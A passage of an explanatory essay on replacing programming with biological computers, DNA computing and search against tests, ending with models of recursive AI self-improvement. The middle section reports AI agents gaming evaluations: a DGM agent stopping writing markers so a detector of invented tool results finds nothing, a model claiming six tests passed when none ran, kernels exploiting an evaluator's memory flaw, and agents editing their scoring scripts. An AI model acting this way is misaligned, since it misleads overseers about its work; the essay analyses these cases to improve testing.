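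Before the cultures could learn this, the team had to find a way to send signals to them. Six settings, such as the pulse strength and the highest pulse rate, had three or four possible values each, giving 1,296 combinations. An automatic search tried them on 26 cultures over more than 4,000 hours of play and found 12 that worked consistently.

The table gives the share of moves that matched the sensor, over five episodes of 30 moves. Random choice would match 33 per cent of the time.

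| | Episode 1 | Episode 3 | Episode 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1 per cent of settings | 39% | 36% | 53% |
| Best 10 per cent of settings | 35% | 36% | 42% |
| Worst 1 per cent of settings | 21% | 20% | 16% |
| Nutrient fluid without cells | 7% | 9% | 9% |

This is the strongest evidence here that cells on a chip can learn a task, because nothing else in the loop could change. However, some of the best 1 per cent were probably lucky, although luck alone would not obviously explain a rise from one episode to the next. The improvement is much smaller in the best 10 per cent. The paper is also a preprint, and its main authors work for the company that sells the hardware.

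The cultures scored 1.18 to 1.25 times as much as a deep reinforcement learning program with the same number of moves, even though the team tried about 9,500 settings for the program. The program needed at least four times as many episodes to catch up. The cultures therefore needed fewer examples, but they took more time. With the best settings, a culture takes 6 to 12 seconds per move, including feedback, so 150 moves take 15 to 30 minutes. A laptop would get through the program's 600 moves in seconds.

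A person could also solve the game by writing three lines: if the smell is on the left, turn left; if it is ahead, go forward; otherwise, turn right. This program would match the sensor 100 per cent of the time. Zhou and colleagues deliberately left out such rules because they wanted to compare ways of learning, which is reasonable for neuroscience. But the three lines are the right comparison for judging whether neurons can spare people the work of programming, and the neurons perform far worse.

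### Racks of neurons in Melbourne and Singapore

Cortical Labs has nonetheless begun to install CL1s in racks. Its Melbourne site has 120 units, which customers can use over the internet. A 20-unit rack opened at the National University of Singapore in August, and the company hopes to expand to about 1,000 units there with the data centre operator DayOne. Bloomberg Law's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026), which reported both projects in March, described such systems as years or decades away from challenging mainstream technology.

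Published neuron counts for the machine differ. Schottlender and colleagues give about 800,000 per culture, while the Doom video and Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, give 200,000. Scientific American gives the larger number as a unit's capacity and the smaller as the number of neurons that played Doom, which may partly explain the difference. The smaller number has better support because Zhou and colleagues report putting 200,000 neurons on each chip in their mixed cultures.

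The reported power figures differed more. The Next Web's *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* originally said that each unit drew 850 to 1,000 watts. On 21 August 2026 it corrected this to about 25 watts per unit and 800 to 1,000 for a full rack. Information Age says 30 watts. The best figure is a measurement by Zhou and colleagues, who found a median of 22.7 watts across 67 units over two days. According to TechSpot, the company's chief executive said that a unit uses less energy than a handheld calculator, which might be true of the cells but can't be true of the whole unit.

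Low power use means little by itself. The Next Web points out that the Singapore announcement includes no benchmark and no figure for how much work the rack does per watt.

### Adleman's seven cities

DNA computing began in 1994, when the computer scientist Leonard Adleman used DNA in test tubes to find a route through seven cities connected by 14 one-way flights. The route had to start at the first city, end at the last, and visit every city exactly once.

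DNA is a chain of four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. Two strands stick together where A faces T and C faces G. Adleman gave each city a random sequence of 20 letters. The strand for a flight consisted of the last ten letters of the departure city followed by the first ten of the arrival city. He also added strands complementary to the cities. Each of these held an arriving flight and a departing flight end to end, and an enzyme joined them. When he mixed trillions of copies of each strand, they assembled themselves into every kind of possible route, nearly all of them wrong. He then removed the wrong ones:

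1. He copied only the strands that began with the first city and ended with the last.
2. He kept only those 140 letters long, since seven cities of 20 letters make 140.
3. For each city in turn, he used its complementary sequence as bait and kept only the strands that stuck to it.

Whatever remained had to be an answer. The chemistry searched all the routes at once, but the laboratory work took about a week, while a person with a pencil could solve the puzzle in about a minute.

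Larger puzzles require too much DNA, and better laboratory technique cannot fix this because the method needs at least one strand for every candidate route. If two flights leave each city, every extra city doubles the number of routes. Seven cities give 2⁶, or 64, routes, and a hundred give 2⁹⁹, or about 6 × 10²⁹. A strand of 2,000 letters weighs about 10⁻¹⁸ grams, so a single copy of each route would weigh about 700,000 tonnes. With three flights from each city, the DNA would weigh about thirty times as much as the Earth.

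An electronic computer that tries every route needs exponentially more time as the puzzle grows, just as Adleman's method needs exponentially more DNA. But programs for such puzzles usually abandon a partial route as soon as it can't succeed, whereas Adleman's method builds complete routes and then discards the wrong ones. In 2002 his group used DNA to solve a logic problem with 20 variables, which has about a million possible answers, few enough for a laptop to check in well under a second.

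### Neural networks made of DNA

Later researchers stopped trying to beat electronic computers on speed and looked for tasks where a liquid computer has an advantage. Kevin Cherry and Lulu Qian of the California Institute of Technology build neural networks from DNA using a reaction called *strand displacement*. A DNA strand attaches to a short exposed section of a double strand and pushes off one of the paired strands, which then does the same elsewhere. Researchers choose the DNA sequences so that these reactions carry out a calculation.

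In their 2018 network, an image has 100 pixels, each with its own DNA sequence, and the strands present in the tube are the black pixels. For each known pattern *j* the reactions compute a sum

*s*ⱼ = Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *x*ᵢ

where *x*ᵢ is 1 if pixel *i* is black and *w*ᵢⱼ is the amount of a weight molecule. Strands representing the different sums then destroy each other in pairs, so only the largest sum survives, and it produces a coloured glow.

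This can be followed by hand on a 3 × 3 grid, where an L covers the left column and bottom row, and a T covers the top row and middle column. An L whose bottom right pixel has moved to the centre shares four pixels with the original L and three with the T. The two kinds of strand cancel one for one, leaving one part of L, so the tube's output indicates an L.

The full network could tell apart handwritten digits from 1 to 9, even in test images with up to 30 of the 100 pixels wrong. However, Cherry and Qian had worked out the weights on an ordinary computer and mixed the molecules accordingly.

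Cherry and Qian's 2025 network, published in *Nature*, learns its weights in the test tube. Each training example is a mixture of DNA strands that represent pixels and a strand that labels the class. A black pixel and a label together activate the weight molecule for that combination, so after several examples the amounts of these molecules form a kind of average of each class. The network then uses these amounts to classify new patterns. Cherry and Qian showed this on three different sets of 100-pixel patterns, with two classes at a time. Two classes and 100 pixels need 200 weights, each with its own separately designed molecule.

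DNA networks are slow. A four-neuron network that Qian and others built in 2011 took eight hours to give an answer, and such reactions still take minutes to hours. The cheapest microcontroller could add up 200 weights in less than a millisecond. Each use also consumes molecules, although Tianqi Song and Qian showed in 2025 that heating can reset some circuits.

Speed matters less when the inputs are already molecules. Without any electronics, a DNA network might one day recognise a pattern of disease markers in a blood sample or control a material that reacts to its surroundings. But humans designed the entire learning rule. Cherry and Qian decided that the network should average its examples, then designed every strand to make it do so.

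### The work that remains

Neurons come nearer to the original hope because nobody designed their learning rule. They need no line-by-line program, but they do need an encoder, a decoder, a feedback scheme, a task and a definition of success, which serves as a fitness function. People had to supply all five in every experiment in which cultures learned. Zhou's 4,000 hours of searching covered only the encoder, and the decoder and feedback came from earlier human designs.

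The cells are also hard to maintain. Zhou's cultures took about 90 days to mature from stem cells. Cortical Labs usually quotes a working life of up to six months, though its chief executive told Information Age that it has kept cells alive for 500 days, with new tubing every five or six months. Even a healthy culture changes over time. In later experiments by Schottlender and colleagues, activity became concentrated in one part of the chip, and accuracy fell even after they adjusted the electrodes.

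When a culture dies, whatever it learned is lost, because no instrument can read out the strength of every connection in a living culture, let alone write those strengths into another. A programmer can copy a trained artificial network to many machines. Thompson's tone circuit had a milder form of this problem, since its settings could be loaded onto a second chip but worked less well there. In Zhou's study, the choice of stimulation settings did carry over between cultures. The search had found these settings and stored them on an ordinary computer.

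Proponents reply that this work is at an early stage and that its main promise is energy efficiency. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and Guo told Scientific American that silicon with similar computing power would need at least a million times as much. That comparison is fair for brains, but the machines on sale are not yet that efficient. A brain has about 86 billion neurons and a CL1 about 200,000, so at 22.7 watts the CL1 uses roughly half a million times as much power per neuron. Most of that power presumably runs the pumps, heating and electronics. Power use per neuron should fall if one life-support system can serve many more cells, but thick tissue needs something like blood vessels to keep its centre alive. The flat cultures in a CL1 avoid this need only by staying small.

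On the tasks tried so far, silicon also needs far fewer resources. The program that Zhou's cultures beat has a single layer of eight artificial neurons. It takes one sensor value as input and chooses among three moves, so it has only 43 adjustable numbers. A microcontroller could run it on a small fraction of a watt.

The argument about learning from few examples is better. Both comparisons with reinforcement learning found that the cultures needed fewer examples, which would be valuable in a robot that can't practise a million times. Kagan's example is making a cup of tea in someone else's house, which people can do at once but is hard for machines. But people have whole brains, shaped by evolution and years of experience with kitchens. It doesn't follow that 200,000 randomly connected neurons share the ability. A laboratory that doesn't sell CL1s could test this by comparing cultures with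 the learning programs that need the fewest examples, on a task that involves several sensors and can't be solved by a three-line program.

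## Writing the test instead of the program

Nearly every system described so far replaces part of programming with a way of scoring programs. Even the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which evolves its evaluators, ranks them by human judgments, and ELITE, which uses no task scores, relies on checks that people wrote. This is worthwhile only if the test is easier to get right than the program. Sometimes it is, but a search is far more likely than a human programmer to produce a program that passes the test without doing what was intended.

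### When checking is cheaper than producing

Factoring shows why it can help to write the test instead of the program, since checking an answer can take far less work than finding it. Dividing 8,051 by each prime in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) takes 23 divisions to reach the factor 83, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The difference grows with the size of the number. In 2020 a team factored a 250-digit number, a computation that would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years, and a laptop can check the result in less than a millisecond.

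AlphaEvolve's matrix methods and AlphaDev's sorting routines are also quick to check, so a search can be practical even when almost all of its candidates are wrong.

Long-term reliability takes much longer to test. Suppose a firm wants a payroll server that fails less than once in 10,000 hours. If failures come at random at exactly that rate, the chance of none in *t* hours is e^(−*t*/10,000), which falls to 5 per cent at about 30,000 hours. The firm would therefore need almost three and a half years without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the server meets the target. For flight software with a target of one failure in a billion hours, the same calculation gives about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once shortens the wait, except for faults that need time to develop, such as a log file that fills the disk after two years.

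People don't even agree on how to score research. A referee can check a paper's calculations in a few days, but it may take ten years to find out whether the idea was any good. A search has to score each candidate much sooner, so its designers use a quick substitute, such as an automated reviewer's opinion.

### Evolved shortcuts

A search improves the score it is given, and people often leave out of that score whatever seems too obvious to mention. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of what can happen as a result. In one, a researcher named Krcah wanted simulated creatures that jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some runs produced tall towers that never moved. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, which a tower can't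 raise by standing still. Some scores rose nearly tenfold. The winning creatures were a few large blocks on a long pole, and they toppled head first, swinging the foot of the pole into the air without jumping.

In another account, GenProg had to repair a faulty sorting program, using tests that checked whether the output was in order. It made the program return an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. In another GenProg experiment, the evaluator compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the evaluator then gave every candidate full marks.

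A programmer knows without being told that a sorting program should return the numbers it received. Once someone has seen the trick, the missing rule is easy to add, and Lehman and colleagues report that with such corrections GenProg eventually produced real repairs. But corrections don't always solve the problem. Physicists who wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon got one with every atom at the same point. After they corrected their model, the next result broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

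Lehman and colleagues picked 32 stories out of 90 submissions, so the collection can't show how often this happens.

### GenProg's patches, checked by hand

GenProg's best-known experiment had a similar problem with its tests. Its developers reported repairs for 55 of 105 bugs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, went through the patches and found the following:

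| Outcome for the 55 "repaired" bugs | Bugs |
|---|---|
| No patch gives the right output even on the original tests | 37 |
| Some patch passes the tests, but none repairs the fault | 16 |
| At least one patch is correct | 2 |

The 37 passed because some of the test scripts didn't check the output, only that the program had finished with an exit code of 0, which normally means that nothing went wrong. The experiment cost $403, so each correct repair cost about $200 instead of the reported $7.32.

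For the other 18 bugs, GenProg had produced 110 patches that passed the tests. Of these, 104 amounted to deleting part of the program or making it stop early. Deletion was the right repair for the Python date bug, but other patches removed features that people wanted or opened security holes. To show how little the evolution had added, Qi and colleagues wrote Kali, a program that can only remove functionality. Its patches passed the tests for 27 bugs and correctly repaired three of them.

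They also reran GenProg on the bugs it had got wrong, with corrected scripts and extra tests. It produced no patches, so the better tests ruled out its false repairs but didn't help it find real ones. One likely reason is that its search space contained few correct patches. A later system's space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg's contained only three of those. The score also gave the search little guidance. Most of the bugs made just one test fail, so a candidate got no credit for being nearly right, as in the hard version of the hundred-bit problem.

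Some of GenProg's failures are understandable. Qi and colleagues judged that 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes to what the program did, and a repair tool can hardly infer a new feature from a failing test.

### Sakana's CUDA kernels

Other ways of cheating a test can be harder to notice than deleting code. In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolution to write kernels in CUDA, the programming system for NVIDIA's GPUs. The company claimed speeds 10 to 100 times those of ordinary PyTorch code. Import AI (2025) recounts that within days a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that they exploited a memory flaw in the evaluator. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reproduces the statement in which Sakana confirmed this and apologised.

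Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a common trick of this kind. The evaluator runs the PyTorch version, then the new kernel, and compares their results. If the kernel's output is assigned the memory that PyTorch has just used, the correct answer is still stored there, so a kernel that does nothing passes the test with a very fast time.

Sakana's engineers knew about this kind of cheating, because they had already thrown out some early results that reused PyTorch's output, but they still missed a case. One reason is that a large search is likely to find even rare flaws in a test. Suppose one kernel in a thousand exploits a flaw and appears to be 50 times as fast, while correct kernels are at most three times as fast. Someone who tries ten kernels will probably never see the flaw. A search through 5,000 has a 99 per cent chance of producing at least one such kernel,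 and it will rank that kernel first. The same test might work for years with human programmers, because few of them would submit a kernel that does nothing.

Sakana AI's announcement also included less dramatic figures that deserved more attention, with a median speed-up of 1.52 on the 186 of 250 tasks that its system improved. In a revised study, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a new version of the system on 200 of the tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13, but it fell to 1.49 when they left out tasks with known loopholes, some of which had produced false speed-ups of 50 to 120. They also built a stricter benchmark that varies the inputs, where the best kernels ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch.

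*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) still had to review the kernels in Sakana's original archive and reject those that gamed the test before comparing its own results with the archive.

Simple physics can rule out the worst false speed-ups. NVIDIA's H100 chip moves about 3.35 trillion bytes a second to and from its main memory. Adding two arrays of a billion bytes each means reading both and writing a third, which takes at least 0.9 milliseconds. If PyTorch needs 1.2 milliseconds, a fiftyfold speed-up is impossible. But this check won't catch a false 1.3-fold speed-up. Kernels are also unusually easy to check, because PyTorch supplies the right output for any input.

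### When the agent can change the evidence

An agent that edits its own code may also be able to edit something the evaluator depends on. Zhang and colleagues found this with DGM when they tried to stop false reports of tool use. When its input included a long record of earlier work, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and invented the result instead of running it. In one example, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

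The detector relied on special markers that an agent's code wrote into the record whenever the agent really used a tool. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool report, and the agent lost points. The maximum score was 2.

The best honest agent reached 1.67 in 150 iterations. Its ancestors had first improved the records of tool use, and later versions removed reports of tools that had never run. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications because it had stopped writing the markers, although its instructions said not to change them. The model then had no markers to imitate, so the detector found nothing, but the problem remained.

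A comment in the edited code describes the change as a switch to a structured format, which sounds like routine tidying and may have been meant that way. Selection favors an edit that disables a detector, whether or not cheating was intended.

Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents and found that such gaming was more frequent when the code was visible. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains that the team caught the trick because DGM records every change, so people could trace the agent's ancestry.

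An obvious precaution is to score agents with code they can't change. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested this in *RewardHackingAgents* on three machine-learning tasks whose scoring script the agents could edit. The agents edited the script in half of the runs without being asked to. Scoring with a clean copy kept outside the agents' reach made these edits useless, but increased running time by 25 to 31 per cent.

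The one-half figure is a poor guide to how often agents tamper in general. It was the same for both language models, and each model drove two kinds of agent, so one kind may have edited the script every time and the other never. One of the models, TinyLlama, is also very small.

Locking the script was not a complete defence either. A scripted attack could still train on the test answers until Atinafu and Cohen also blocked access to the answer files. Locking the script would not have protected the marker experiment, where the detector was already hidden but examined evidence produced by the agent's own code.

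### Broken tasks in SWE-bench

DGM's main results depend on SWE-bench Verified, which Zhang and colleagues chose because people had filtered it to include only solvable tasks. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had organised the filtering, stopped using the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 138 tasks, out of 500, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the audited tasks, or about 82, equal to 16 per cent of the whole benchmark.

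In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One test for the code-checking tool Pylint tries to import a function called get_annotation. The task description doesn't give that name, so a solution that uses a different one fails. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests were too wide. For example, a task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one fault, but its tests cover three. OpenAI also found signs that some of the tasks were in models' training data.

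OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. In July it withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, put the share of broken tasks at about 30 per cent. The public set has 731 tasks, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, so roughly 220 would be broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a programmer's independent audit of the full set, reports that 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks are unsolvable. The testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

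High scores on such a benchmark are suspicious. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, an agent that solved only the sound tasks, and all of them, would score 70 per cent. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, a second-hand summary of the audit, gives a best pass rate of 80.3 per cent. At least ten points of that would have to come from broken tasks, through lenient tests, lucky guesses or memory. DGM, the Huxley-Gödel Machine and ELITE all ended between 85 and 89 per cent on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks, so they probably passed some broken ones too, unless those 60 had a much smaller share of broken tasks than the rest.

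The audits don't overturn DGM's rise from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. The score is far below any ceiling the flaws impose, both agents used the same language model, and the evolved agent also improved on Polyglot. But the score doesn't mean the agent can fix half of all real bugs. Small differences between strong agents mean even less, since one task in 60 is worth 1.7 points and about 18 of the 60 may be broken. A search may also favour the wrong skill. If finding the expected function name in a project's history earns points and a correct solution with another name doesn't, selection will produce agents that search the history.

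### Hidden tests, proofs and automated judges

Keeping some tests hidden from the search gives a fairer score. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses hidden tests to check thousands of attempts by three leading models to speed up kernels and improve algorithms. On KernelBench, 73.8 per cent of the optimisations raised the visible score without raising the hidden one, as did 46.8 per cent on ALE-Bench, a set of programming-contest problems. The share grew with longer searches, from 26.4 per cent after 10 steps to 57.8 per cent after 100. The paper counts all of this as reward hacking, which is too broad because it would include an honest optimisation that suits only the visible inputs, though the visible score is unreliable in either case.

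Hidden tests work only if they resemble real use so closely that candidates can't tell the two apart. The biologist Charles Ofria wanted to keep his digital organisms from replicating faster over time, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and removed any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway, because the test environment always used the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when given them. When Ofria varied the inputs, organisms evolved that replicated faster only at random times, so some passed the test. He solved the problem only when he tracked replication in the real environment.

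A formal proof covers every input, as STOKE's equivalence proofs do, but it shows only that the program meets the specification someone wrote. If a sorting specification requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and a proof would confirm that. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. For larger programs, both the specification and the proof are hard to write. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines, meets its specification. The proof took about 20 person-years. Language models could reduce that effort, because a proof checker rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it, but people would still have to decide whether the specification describes what they want.

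Where nobody can write a specification, a language model can act as the judge. Lange and colleagues tuned three judges to spot faulty GPU kernels. They were right 82 per cent of the time about compilation, 80 per cent about memory access and 73 per cent about numerical results, where guessing would give 50 per cent. With only 30 kernels in each set, the margin of error is about 15 points. That was accurate enough to discard weak candidates before testing the rest on a GPU. The judges would be a poor final test, since a search would soon find kernels that they get wrong.

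In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, asking a model to criticise its own work reduced gaming on KernelBench by 17 to 19 points in some cases. It had no consistent effect on ALE-Bench, and in some settings gaming increased.

### Can people review code they didn't write?

The remaining safeguard is human review, which caught both the CUDA exploit and the missing markers but has a mixed record. Before Qi's study, other researchers had asked programmers to answer maintenance questions about some of GenProg's patches. The programmers did as well as they did with human-written patches, and with less effort. There is no sign that any of them noticed the patches were wrong. A deletion is easy to read, and the researchers hadn't asked them to look for errors.

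Reviewers who know a project well find much more. In March 2026 the research organisation METR reported that maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified would have rejected about half of the machine-written patches that passed the benchmark's tests. This is good evidence that people can judge code they didn't write, but these maintainers had years of experience with the surrounding code, much of it gained by writing that code.

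People may gain less of that experience as machines write more code. In a randomised trial that Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic published in January 2026, 52 software engineers, most of them junior, completed tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a later quiz about the library, and those who worked by hand averaged 67 per cent. The gap was largest on questions about finding bugs, the skill that reviewers need most. The trial covered a single session, so it can't show whether the engineers would have caught up later.

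Reviewing tests is hard work too. People screened SWE-bench Verified before its release but missed the flaws. The 2026 audit needed at least 828 separate reviews to check the tests for 138 changes that programmers had made years earlier. NeuronFeed reports that in the SWE-bench Pro audit, people were also better at this than AI agents, flagging 9.4 per cent of tasks for tests that covered too little, compared with 4.1 per cent for the agents.

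People can check an evaluator once and then use it on thousands of candidate programs. Reading the candidates themselves soon becomes impractical. At 300 lines an hour, a reviewer needs 100 hours to read 30,000 lines, which a group of coding agents can write overnight. Reviewers therefore have to choose what to read. Sakana's kernels were an easy choice because a hundredfold speed-up is hard to believe, but reviewers would have no such reason to suspect a payroll program that gets a few part-time pensions slightly wrong.

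## Whether self-improvement speeds itself up

Even with reliable tests, a system that improves itself won't necessarily improve faster and faster. Whether AI research speeds itself up depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. The evolved meta agents in *Hyperagents* became better at improving other agents, but AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent cut in Gemini's training time does little to help find the next saving.

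### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument that self-improvement would accelerate in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so it could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make.

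"Unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose the first successor is 10 per cent better than the original machine, the next is 5 per cent better than that, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, forever, but none is more than about 21 per cent better than the original. The main question in Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* is therefore the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much intelligence a system gains by applying its intelligence to itself.

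### A model with one important number

A simple model makes the question precise:

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^*k*

Here *A* is capability and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it rises. The constant *c* sets the initial speed, and *k* measures how strongly capability speeds up its own growth. The model holds everything else fixed, including the number of chips and researchers. Each case in the table starts at *A* = 1 with *c* = 0.5 per year.

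| Years | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 3.9 | 3.90 | 7.03 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |
| 10 | 12.25 | 148 | |

Each doubling takes 2^(1−*k*) times as long as the one before. With *k* at 0.5, the first three doublings take 1.7, 2.3 and 3.3 years, so growth continues but keeps slowing. With *k* at 1, every doubling takes 1.4 years. With *k* at 1.5, they take 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6 years, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

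After one year the three cases are still close together, so a short record isn't enough to tell them apart. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point with a "reproduction number" like the one for epidemics. Feedback can pass the critical value before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can be rapid without feedback passing that value.

The growth in the last column could not continue to infinity in practice. The eleventh doubling takes 13 days and the twenty-first takes ten hours, which is impossible if training a new model takes two months. Toby Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth of this kind requires the time for each cycle of the feedback loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. He also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. For example, if each generation takes a year and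 multiplies capability by 2, then 3, then 4, then 5, capability rises 120-fold in four years.

Fast growth also doesn't prove that *k* is high, because in practice the inputs grow too. If *k* is 0.5 but *c* doubles every year, *A* eventually quadruples every year, and its growth slows only when *c* stops growing. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year and the staff of the leading laboratories two- to threefold, so recent progress would look impressive even if *k* were well below 1.

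### What holds *k* down

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply this test to algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a model of given ability needs half as much computing to train. They split *k* into the direct effect of existing algorithms on finding new ones and the effect of better AI on research.

The direct effect is probably well below 1. Economists have found this in industries from farming to semiconductors, where the easy discoveries come first and each later one takes more work. If the direct effect is 0.2, the effect of better AI has to exceed 0.8 for self-improvement to speed itself up. Each doubling of efficiency would then have to make AI useful enough to raise the rate of discovery by more than 74 per cent.

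A shortage of computing power weakens that effect, because researchers have to test most ideas by training something. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and other work outside the final training runs. A laboratory whose agents have ten times as many ideas but no more chips can't run ten times as many experiments. It gains only if the agents choose better experiments or make them use less computing power. Some algorithms also help mainly at large scale, so a laboratory that discovers one may have to wait for a bigger data centre to benefit from it.

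AI may also speed up only some parts of the work, and the remaining parts limit the total gain (Amdahl's law), as happened with AlphaEvolve's kernels. Some parts have little room to improve. A kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows.

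Running more agents may not help much either. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that agents working in parallel solve many problems faster but add little ability to solve harder ones, though he says there is less experimental data than he would like.

Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data. This loop could sustain an acceleration that software alone could not, but it depends on how quickly companies can build factories and power stations.

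### What the laboratories report

In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic report that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. They also report that lines merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. These figures measure code and give little information about research. If coding takes 30 per cent of a project's time and AI does four-fifths of it instantly, the whole project goes only about 1.3 times as fast, by Amdahl's law.

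Anthropic's September post on the pace of AI development comes closer to measuring research. It reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Such a steep rise in six months would be important, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

The company also tests its models by asking them to speed up code that trains a small language model. The speed-up has risen from about 3 times with an earlier Claude to about 52 times. This is strong evidence that the models are skilled at optimising code, but engineers have already tuned the code that trains Claude itself, so it has much less room for improvement.

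OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and according to Help Net Security they had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. In July OpenAI had reported that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models rose 100-fold in six months. That suggests its researchers find the models useful, but the figure measures computing use rather than research output, and the starting share may have been tiny.

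Anthropic's conclusions about its overall pace were more modest than these figures suggest. In its August public risk report, it said that AI was making research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it found no sustained doubling of the pace attributable to AI. It put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

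### From code to finished work

Research outside the laboratories helps explain why so much more code might bring only modestly more progress. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match. If this relationship holds at every scale, doubling the amount of code brings about 19 per cent more releases, and increasing it eightfold brings about 70 per cent more. Applying the second figure to AI research is a long extrapolation from ordinary software, but it is much closer to Anthropic's own estimate of its speed-up than to an eightfold speed-up.

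In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could do the research itself. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A second run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar result. Using unpublished work was a good choice because the models couldn't have seen the answers in training. However, two papers are a very small sample, and an agent that can't yet produce an acceptable paper by itself may still save a researcher weeks of work.

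### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the whole loop by multiplying three numbers, with acceleration if the product exceeds 1:

- *The return to research.* Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling every year, so this is about 1.
- *The effect of algorithms on capability.* Multiplying efficiency by *e* (about 2.7) adds about 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.
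- *The effect of capability on research.* This is the number nobody has measured well.

The product exceeds 1 if the third number is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra index point has to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. One point is the amount by which Claude Opus 4.8 outscores Opus 4.7.

To see whether AI has been that useful, Cunningham and colleagues use Anthropic employees' estimate that Claude made them four times as productive. The models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, so productivity rose by about 9 per cent per point (ln(4)/16). This puts the loop's strength at about 0.56. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration on their own, though they seem to be strengthening.

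Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical. He estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, which puts its present strength at 0.1 to 0.2. Small changes to the inputs can move Cunningham's result a long way in either direction:

| Inputs | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| As published | 0.56 |
| Staff are 1.5 times as productive, not 4 | 0.16 |
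| Efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 1.18 |

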